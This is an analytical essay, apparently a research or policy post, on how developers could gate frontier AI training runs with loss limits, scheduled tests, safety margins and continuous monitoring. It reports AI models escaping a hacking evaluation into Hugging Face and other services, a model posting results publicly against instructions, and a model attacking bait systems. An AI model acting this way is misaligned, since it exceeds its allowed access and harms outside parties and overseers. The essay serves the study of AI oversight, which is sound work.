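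No one knows the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's code, as Pachocki acknowledges. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the reducible error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 15%. In the first case, the model would be much closer to the best possible prediction, and further small reductions in loss could matter a great deal.

### The acceleration of 2026

Two days after the essay, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

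Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Reaching 0.68 would take about six months at the new rate. Counting from November 2026, researchers who thought they had until the middle of 2029 to build better monitors would have until the spring of 2027. The acceleration undermines plans that assume a limit is years away, but it doesn't undermine the forecast for a single run, because a scaling law relates loss to compute regardless of the date.

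How long the new rate will last depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, the fast decline is a one-off and should slow when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the faster decline is a measurement artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this, but notes that the held-out sample is small and that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. That change came two years before the 2026 break, so it cannot explain it.

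Nine months of data is too little to tell whether the faster rate reflects a catch-up or a lasting change. A developer can set a loss limit without knowing which, because the limit takes effect whenever a planned run would cross it. But the developer needs to assume a rate to decide how urgently to work on the milestone, and the faster rate is the prudent assumption.

Broad indices of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR's researchers, who hypothesize that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. Whatever the explanation, the measure has diverged from what it is supposed to measure.

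### Gains from reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss and capability had diverged before, in the opposite direction. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, at about the time that laboratories turned to RL and reasoning models. Yet OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

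This is Kaplan's first objection to a loss limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports the comparisons below, which use AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

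If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a first limit of 0.90, GPT-4.5 would have broken it, while o3 and o1, the model that began the change, would have complied. The limit would have failed as a gate, because o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5. Loss still clearly matters when other things are equal. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and neither had the long RL training in reasoning that produced o1 and o3.

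Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading laboratories.

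"At most" may be too strong. Laboratories were improving pretraining throughout this period, so we can't tell from the data how RL would fare with pretraining frozen. RL might stop producing gains, and then the cap would slow progress by more than half. Or laboratories might put all their effort into RL, and the cap would slow it by less. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, find it plausible that RL and similar methods could turn a pretrained model as good as today's into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find a way to build stronger models under the cap.

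Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards RL, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. The two chief scientists' arguments conflict here, because gains from pretraining make written reasoning less informative, while RL with tools can do irreversible damage. Pachocki himself says that a model that generally thinks in an aligned way can learn to bend its reasoning to reach the goal after enough training on very hard objectives. A developer that kept to a loss limit and ran more RL with tools instead could end up with a more dangerous run than the one it gave up.

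### Comparing laboratories and catching cheats

The objections about measurement are easier to answer. The mismatch that Davidmanheim pointed out between OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens has a known remedy. *The weighted perplexity benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, multiplies the number of tokens in a text by the loss per token to get each model's total loss. Dividing both totals by the same token count makes them comparable.

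Suppose one company's model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 on each, for a total of 800. Another company's model splits the same text into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 0.65 on each, for a total of 845. The second model has a lower loss per token, but it predicts the text less well, with an adjusted loss of 0.845.

Both models must be tested on the same text, which neither may have seen in training. Companies currently use their own texts and code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. Ivanov has done something similar for open models, using web pages, code and other text newer than the models' training data. The choice of text made little difference to the results, which weakens the complaint that testing on code makes recent models look too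 good in OpenAI's figures.

Deliberate cheating is a harder problem. Under a loss limit, a laboratory gains by making its model look bad, which is the opposite of what it would do to pass a capability test. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a training set chosen to worsen predictions on the test text, or a training objective slightly different from next-token prediction. It may also be unclear whether such a choice is cheating.

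Loss can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. For example, a model that chooses between two answers with 99.9% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.69. One that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.50. The first model is more accurate, but its higher loss puts it further from the limit.

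Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to check for hidden abilities. That access would make gross cheating difficult. Davidmanheim also thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. These are reasons to appoint an auditor with such powers, and any other measure would need the same auditor.

### Adding a second measure

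Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. The last two are closer than loss is to what people fear. But a developer can measure a model's ability to evade monitoring only once the model exists, and nobody has a scaling law for it like the one for loss.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens while the limit holds. Researchers would keep inventing better algorithms that their employers could not yet use in a large run. If the limit were lifted or broken, or if somebody stole the algorithms, capabilities would jump. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang, and would prevent it by limiting research on pretraining algorithms as well as the runs. They also discuss moving compute away from capabilities research and delaying deployment, though both create overhangs of their own. In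 a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman ranks caps on compute first and delays to deployment second, and considers limits on a model's capabilities a bad way to slow AI down. Davidmanheim would begin by stopping all training until there are agreed rules.

An overhang makes a limit less useful but not harmful, unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good. Larsen and colleagues largely agree. They would welcome a loss limit under a reasonable adjudicator, even in its present form, because they think AI progress should slow down now in any case, which makes the exact position of the limit less important. A developer that does not share this view must explain why it chose 0.70 rather than 0.74, with only a few past steps in the published record to reason from. The cautious choice is a limit just below the loss of models whose behaviour it has already studied at length,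 since it has no direct knowledge of models with still lower loss.

The objection from RL is more serious because it shows that a limit on loss is not enough. An auditor or a better test set would not have made o3's loss any lower. The developer needs a separate limit on RL, and RL compute is the only quantity it can fix in advance. This limit would at least remove the incentive to use RL to make up for what the loss limit forbids in pretraining. Like every compute limit, however, it becomes less effective as methods improve, and the problem is probably worse for RL because its methods are newer and may still be improving quickly.

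Before the run, a developer can set limits on how far pretraining goes and how much computation follows it. Because the developer cannot determine in advance what the model will be able to do at the end of that computation, it has to test the model during the run.

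## Testing at set intervals during a run

Shevlane and colleagues recommend interval testing that starts before the run, with weaker models that might give early warning. These are models from earlier runs and the experimental models that lead up to the new one. The developer tests them, forecasts how the full-sized model will do, and looks for areas where larger models behave worse than smaller ones. Shevlane and colleagues add that a mature system of regulation could require an outside auditor or regulator to approve a risky run.

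Each test measures the model's capabilities only at that point in the run, and they grow as training continues. The developer therefore has to make two choices that depend on each other: how often to test, and how far below the dangerous level to set the threshold for stopping the run.

### How the interval and the margin fit together

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic also set a safety margin, which it calls a buffer. A test was meant to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

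Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D. With a margin of M, the tests raise the alarm at D/M, so a model that passes may be just below that level. If its effective compute grows by a factor g before the next result arrives, it can reach almost gD/M. This is below D only if

g ≤ M

With Anthropic's figures, a model that barely passed one test could reach two-thirds of D by the next. With an eightfold interval, it could exceed D by a third before the next test. The growth factor, g, has to include any training that continues while the testers work. Suppose the previous test was on day 20, and the run reaches the fourfold mark on day 80 but continues for 15 days until the results are ready. Assuming steady progress, g is 4.75.

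Setting test intervals by effective compute can leave long gaps between tests. For example, a 100-day run on a constant number of chips might end with ten times the effective compute of the last model tested. If a test is due at every fourfold increase, the first falls on day 40, and the run ends before the next, which is due at 16 times. The developer could train for the last 60 days without another test and stay within the margin, because effective compute grows only 2.5 times in that period. But if RL then improves a dangerous ability as much as a further threefold increase in effective compute would have, the total growth is equivalent to 7.5 times, which exceeds the margin.

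Any interval measured this way is least reliable for RL, as is a limit on pretraining loss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) explains that the company counts gains from fine-tuning and better elicitation in calendar time because it has no better measure of their effect. A developer could instead set the interval by RL compute or by the model's scores on tests of the dangerous ability.

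With a wide margin, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or pause the run even though the model is probably still harmless. The developer also has to know how large the margin is, which means estimating how much more training would take the model from its present score to the dangerous level. Anthropic soon found that it could not estimate this reliably.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

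Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table follows the parts that matter for a training run.

| Version | In force from | Testing and margin | Commitment to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute and every three months; 6× margin | Pause if safeguards for the next level are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | At 4× or after six months of improvements; no fixed margin | Kept |
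| 2.1 | March 2025 | Same intervals; new capability thresholds | Kept |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No change; narrower security standard | Kept |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk report every three to six months; no interval in effective compute | Delay only in stated competitive situations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research | Same, with an explicit freedom to pause in other cases |
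| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust may demand outside review | No change |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised rules for extra reports on single models | No change |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Reports describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier | No change |

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the 2024 changes. The three-month interval had forced teams to keep repeating tests when they could have been making them more thorough. Anthropic also replaced the sixfold margin with testers' informal estimates of how further training and research would change the results, because the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to predict confidently how large a margin should be.

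By October 2024, Anthropic had already missed its own targets. That month, on the web page where it logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late, that those in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that some lacked basic elicitation techniques. The delay hardly matters, but the missing margin is more serious, because without it the developer can infer nothing from a pass about the months before the next test. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

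From version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic partly replaced the margin with a burden of proof. It had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat the model as having passed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. This protects against uncertain results without requiring anyone to calculate a sixfold distance, but it depends on judgement, which gets harder as models approach the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that it could rule out automation of an entry-level researcher's work only through assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

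The largest change came later that month, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under the earlier versions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

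Two commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race where even one relevant competitor cannot make that argument, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

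This weakens the policy as a decision gate. The chief executive and a designated safety officer still approve each risk report and decide on further development. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that other companies create anyway, the board and the trust must also approve. But in the ordinary case of a close race, no result obliges them to stop. The reports also aren't tied to stages of a run. Anthropic does a separate analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks within 30 days of determining that it does, but sets no date for making that determination.

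A calendar interval also gets less safe as progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of the normal ninefold. At the normal rate, effective compute grows threefold in six months, well within the old sixfold margin. At the doubled rate it grows ninefold in six months, and exceeds the sixfold margin in less than five. These figures are illustrative, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for a doubled rate. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model met the threshold by itself.

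The months before that announcement show how small the margin can be near a threshold. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved thought it probably had not. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. The policy allows Anthropic to count an acceleration that it expects, which restores some margin, but outsiders can't judge how good that margin is because Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts.

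Anthropic's recent holds have come before or after a training run. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues for a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The delay and the 14-day wait would help with a danger that testers can find before or after training, but not with one that emerges and does harm during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that capabilities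 might change suddenly with scale.

### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company's early-warning tests raise an alert when a model might reach one of these levels before the next round of tests. This is the condition g ≤ M in words, and it makes the alert level depend on the testing schedule.

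The first version of Google DeepMind's framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework used a twofold increase. A sixfold interval would have used up all of Anthropic's original margin. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its numbers with a more general commitment, under which it may test more often or move the alert level if the rate of progress suggests that its margin is no longer adequate. This is the right adjustment, but without published figures outsiders can't tell whether the company has made it. The September 2025 version added a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research.

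The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For models with systemic risk, signatories must define trigger points throughout the model's life and run lighter tests at each. The trigger points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or the tools a model can use. A fuller assessment comes before release. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that understate what the model can do. They may continue development only if they find the risks acceptable.

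On paper this is closer to a decision gate than Anthropic's present policy, because an unacceptable result is supposed to stop development whatever competitors do. Companies can also set a trigger at the model's first use of tools, which suits RL much better than an interval measured only in compute. The weakness is that each company chooses its own trigger points and its own standard of acceptable risk. A signatory could comply by testing only a few times during a long run, so it still has to work out how many tests it needs.

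### How many tests to run

Engineers have a similar problem when they test a design, because a fault costs more to correct the longer it goes unnoticed. In *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, Thomke and Bell (2001) found that in the simplest case the best number of tests is the square root of the avoidable cost divided by the cost of one test.

The same reasoning works for a training run if undetected danger does harm at a steady rate. Let the run last T days and include n evenly spaced tests, each costing c. With probability P, a dangerous capability appears at some point, and any day is as likely as any other. From then until the next test, it causes an expected harm of h a day. The gap between tests is T/n days, so the average wait for the next one is half of that, and the total expected cost is

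cn + PhT/(2n)

Extra tests raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

n = √(PhT/2c)

The avoidable harm is PhT/2, the expected harm if the only test comes on the last day. With P = 0.2, h = 5, T = 100 and c = 0.5, the formula gives ten tests, one every ten days. The developer then spends 5 on testing and expects harm of 5, for a total of 10. The number of tests need not be exact, since the total rises only to 12.5 with either five or twenty.

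The number of tests is proportional to the square root of the daily harm. If a model with tools would do 100 times as much daily harm as one in pretraining, the developer should test it ten times as often. With the other figures unchanged, a daily harm of 0.05 in pretraining would justify a single test.

The formula holds only if every test finds a capability that is present. If each test finds it with probability s, and missing it once doesn't make the next test more likely to miss it, the average delay is (1/s − ½) intervals. Quarterly tests with a 50% chance of finding a dangerous capability take 4.5 months on average to find it. Tests every six months with a 90% chance take about 3.7 months. If Anthropic's move from three months to six raised the detection rate to 90%, it would have shortened the average delay only if the quarterly tests had caught less than about 58% of dangerous capabilities.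 Anthropic has not published the detection rates needed to tell whether it did.

Repeated testing helps less if the tests all miss the same problems. Thomke and Bell recommend a few accurate tests when each refines the one before, and a larger number of cheaper tests when they find different problems. A developer that gives every checkpoint the same questions is closer to the first case, so it should spend more of its budget on better tests.

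The square-root formula fails when the harm is one large event. Suppose a model does damage of H, all at once, d days after the capability appears. A test prevents this only if it falls within those d days. With n evenly spaced tests, the chance of that is nd/T, which rises to 1 when the tests are d days apart. Each test up to that point prevents an expected loss of PHd/T. The developer should run T/d tests if this is more than c, and none if it is less.

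With H = 400 and the other figures as before, the developer should run twenty tests if the harm comes five days after onset, because each test costs 0.5 and prevents an expected loss of 4. If the harm comes half a day after onset, complete protection would take 200 tests, each preventing an expected loss of only 0.4. That is less than a test costs, so the developer should run none and is left with an expected loss of 80. If the harm comes at onset, testing cannot prevent it.

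A safety margin gives the developer more days. If the alarm goes off at a level that the model passes five days before it becomes dangerous, d is at least 5 even when the harm is immediate, and twenty tests are enough. This works only if the tests detect a weaker form of the ability first. If an ability gives no such sign, the developer has to contain the model during training or decide not to run it.

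### False alarms

A developer that tests more often will also stop more often for no reason. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If each test of a safe model has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in twenty tests is 64%. If each false alarm leads to a hold that costs 30 in idle machines and lost time, a test of a safe model costs 0.5 plus an expected 1.5 for the hold. Using this total of 2 in the square-root formula cuts the best number of tests from ten to five.

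Medical researchers met this problem when they began to run interim analyses, which examine a clinical trial's results before the trial has finished. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) showed that ten looks at the data, each with a 5% error rate, give a 19% chance of wrongly finding an effect. Ten independent tests would give a 40% chance, but each look includes the data from earlier ones. For ten tests of one AI model at the same error rate, the chance is probably between 19% and 40%, because the tests share many questions but the model changes between them.

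The usual remedy is to fix the error rate for the whole trial and divide it among the looks. Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same stricter standard at every look, which for ten looks means an error rate of about 1% each. O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 a standard that starts extremely strict and loosens to nearly the ordinary level by the end. Lan and DeMets generalised the idea in 1983 by having researchers decide beforehand how quickly to use up the permitted error as the data come in. Researchers can then add or move a look without exceeding the overall error rate.

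An AI developer could adopt the error budget, but it should not copy the strict standards without counting the dangerous models they would miss. Ten independent tests have a 5% chance of producing at least one false alarm if each has a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. Suppose test scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, and dangerous models score 2.5 points higher on average than safe ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would lower the share of dangerous models caught at each test from 80% to 47%. In the three-stage example, where a finished dangerous model caused a loss of 400, the harm from missing more dangerous models would outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

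O'Brien and Fleming's stricter thresholds for early tests don't suit training runs either. Early results in a clinical trial are less reliable because they come from few patients, and researchers can wait for more data on the same treatment. But a model changes between day 10 and day 50, and the early test may be the only one that could catch a danger in time. The developer should accept more false alarms where a miss would do the most damage. It could allow a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of five tests in pretraining and 3% at each of five in RL with tools, which gives about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm during the run.

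A false alarm is also less disruptive if it triggers a short hold, rather than ending the run, while a separate team runs a second test. If that test also has a 5% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of those in the first, the chance that a safe model fails both tests at one or more of ten test points is about 2.5%. Some dangerous models will pass the second test, so it should be the more thorough of the two, and the run should stay on hold until the results are in.

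Trials also use an independent committee to examine the interim data, which the company paying for the trial usually does not see. The committee commonly accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial for harm than for stopping it early for success. A developer could give an outside committee the same role and write down the number of tests, the alarm levels and the response to each result before the run begins. If the developer adds a test after a bad result, the committee can then count it against the error budget instead of letting the developer test again until the model passes.

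## Continuing until warning signs appear

If a dangerous capability does harm within half a day of appearing, no affordable schedule of tests will prevent most of that harm. A developer can respond much faster if it monitors the model's behaviour continuously. Under this approach, the developer continues the run until the evidence warrants a pause.

### The case for watching

Gates fixed in advance may fall at the wrong moments. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. According to the post, a model's risks could therefore change over a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's original fourfold interval unsafe and OpenAI's twofold interval preferable. A capability could also emerge over an even smaller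 increase in compute.

Scheduled tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, the model was told to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people had already used the method in their own work.

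OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task instead of each action alone. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

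This is good evidence that monitoring can reveal what tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the set was small and a replayed model does not always try the same thing again, as OpenAI acknowledges.

Smaller runs can provide some of the evidence a developer lacks before a large run. A small RL run that uses the same tools, isolation and monitors as the large one can reveal faults in them cheaply. It provides less evidence about the larger model, which will put more strain on the same defences.

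Monitoring is also limited because it detects only what a model does, not what it could do. A model that could break into a bank but has never tried will not set off an alarm, and during pretraining there is almost no behavior to monitor. A developer that continues by default therefore still needs to test for capabilities. OpenAI's most important warning in August 2026 came from such tests.

### The Critical level

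OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

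In hacking, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

For all three categories, the rule is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

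This has the form of a decision gate, but OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending a halt, and the 2025 framework does not include one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance would suffice, so the document commits the company to little. The post also says that the Critical level for hacking sounds extremely high, which would leave little safety margin.

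The framework is looser about timing than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to evaluations before, during and after training. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tests models before deployment, and picks a checkpoint to test during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group's involvement, but the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

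The 2023 version included a worked example that resembles what happened three years later. In it, OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical level in hacking within six months, once its training is complete. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are in place, and an outside audit confirms that they are sufficient before OpenAI develops the model to that level. The document also calls pausing a last resort, though it may be necessary.

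OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, depends on legal compute thresholds. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company still treated the Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on those thresholds, as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### From the July incident to the August hold

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days. OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a gate before release would not have applied to it.

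OpenAI had received warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, one of its teams noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. The evaluation continued, and the company's monitoring did not yet cover every workload that used tools.

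The incident is a serious objection to continuing by default. OpenAI had evidence for a hold weeks before the harm. The problem was the lack of a rule requiring a stop after an alert, not slow detection.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume.

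A different kind of warning came on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, continued the work that did, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It was right to act before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold, because the threshold is so high.

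On August 18, OpenAI disclosed two larger pauses. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. OpenAI continued smaller runs and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before the large run went ahead. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

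OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, eleven days after the warning about Astra. OpenAI therefore had to work out what a Critical standard required when the model it would apply to already existed.

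Anthropic reached the opposite decision in the same few days. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The companies had different models and had seen different incidents, so both may have been right. But no one can judge either decision by the rule "hold when the evidence warrants it" unless the developer has said beforehand what evidence would count.

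### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's new monitoring rules come closest to supplying this. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use with tools.

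OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors find something concerning. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

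The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If it had covered the July evaluation, staff would have had to stop, because they could hardly have shown that the June 27 alert was false. The rule also shortens the delay from weeks to about an hour. But a thousand copies of a model that each act every ten seconds take 360,000 actions in an hour, so the developer still needs isolation to limit what those actions can reach. The hour is also counted only from when the monitors detect something.

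OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to inference compute, though the overhead varies a good deal between workloads. Whether monitoring is worthwhile depends on how much the monitors miss. In the earlier example, a 100-day run had a 20% chance of a dangerous capability that does harm of 5 a day, and ten perfect tests kept the total expected cost to 10. If that run also uses inference worth 30, monitoring it costs 6. The table compares testing with monitoring, assuming that the monitor responds within an hour to the dangers it catches and never detects the others.

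| Method | Cost of watching or testing | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten perfect tests | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Monitor that catches everything | 6 | 0.04 | about 6 |
| Monitor that catches 90% | 6 | 5 | about 11 |
| Monitor that catches 90%, with three perfect tests | 7.5 | 1.7 | about 9.2 |

The monitor alone beats the ten tests only if it catches more than about 92% of dangers. A less reliable monitor is still worth having if the developer adds a few tests to find the dangers it misses.

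### How the held run restarted

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The condition OpenAI had set ten days earlier was somewhat broader, calling for more evidence of alignment as well as better safeguards. The announcement does not include results from the large run or what the smaller runs had shown about it.

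The closest thing to such evidence is a set of tests on Astra. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July incident and added bait: surrounding systems that a model might attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to bypass an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission to act.

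This is a large improvement on the earlier failure, but the run on hold was meant to train future versions of Astra, and further RL can change how a model behaves. Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model makes no attempts in 100 independent tests, its rate of attempts could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would make 3,000 attempts over 100,000 training tasks.

In the same announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had given that label. By then the large run had been going for four days. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of the new controls, although a plain reading of its framework might suggest that it should have halted all of Astra's development. Letting the rest continue was consistent with the framework only if the new controls met a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did.

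### The second halt

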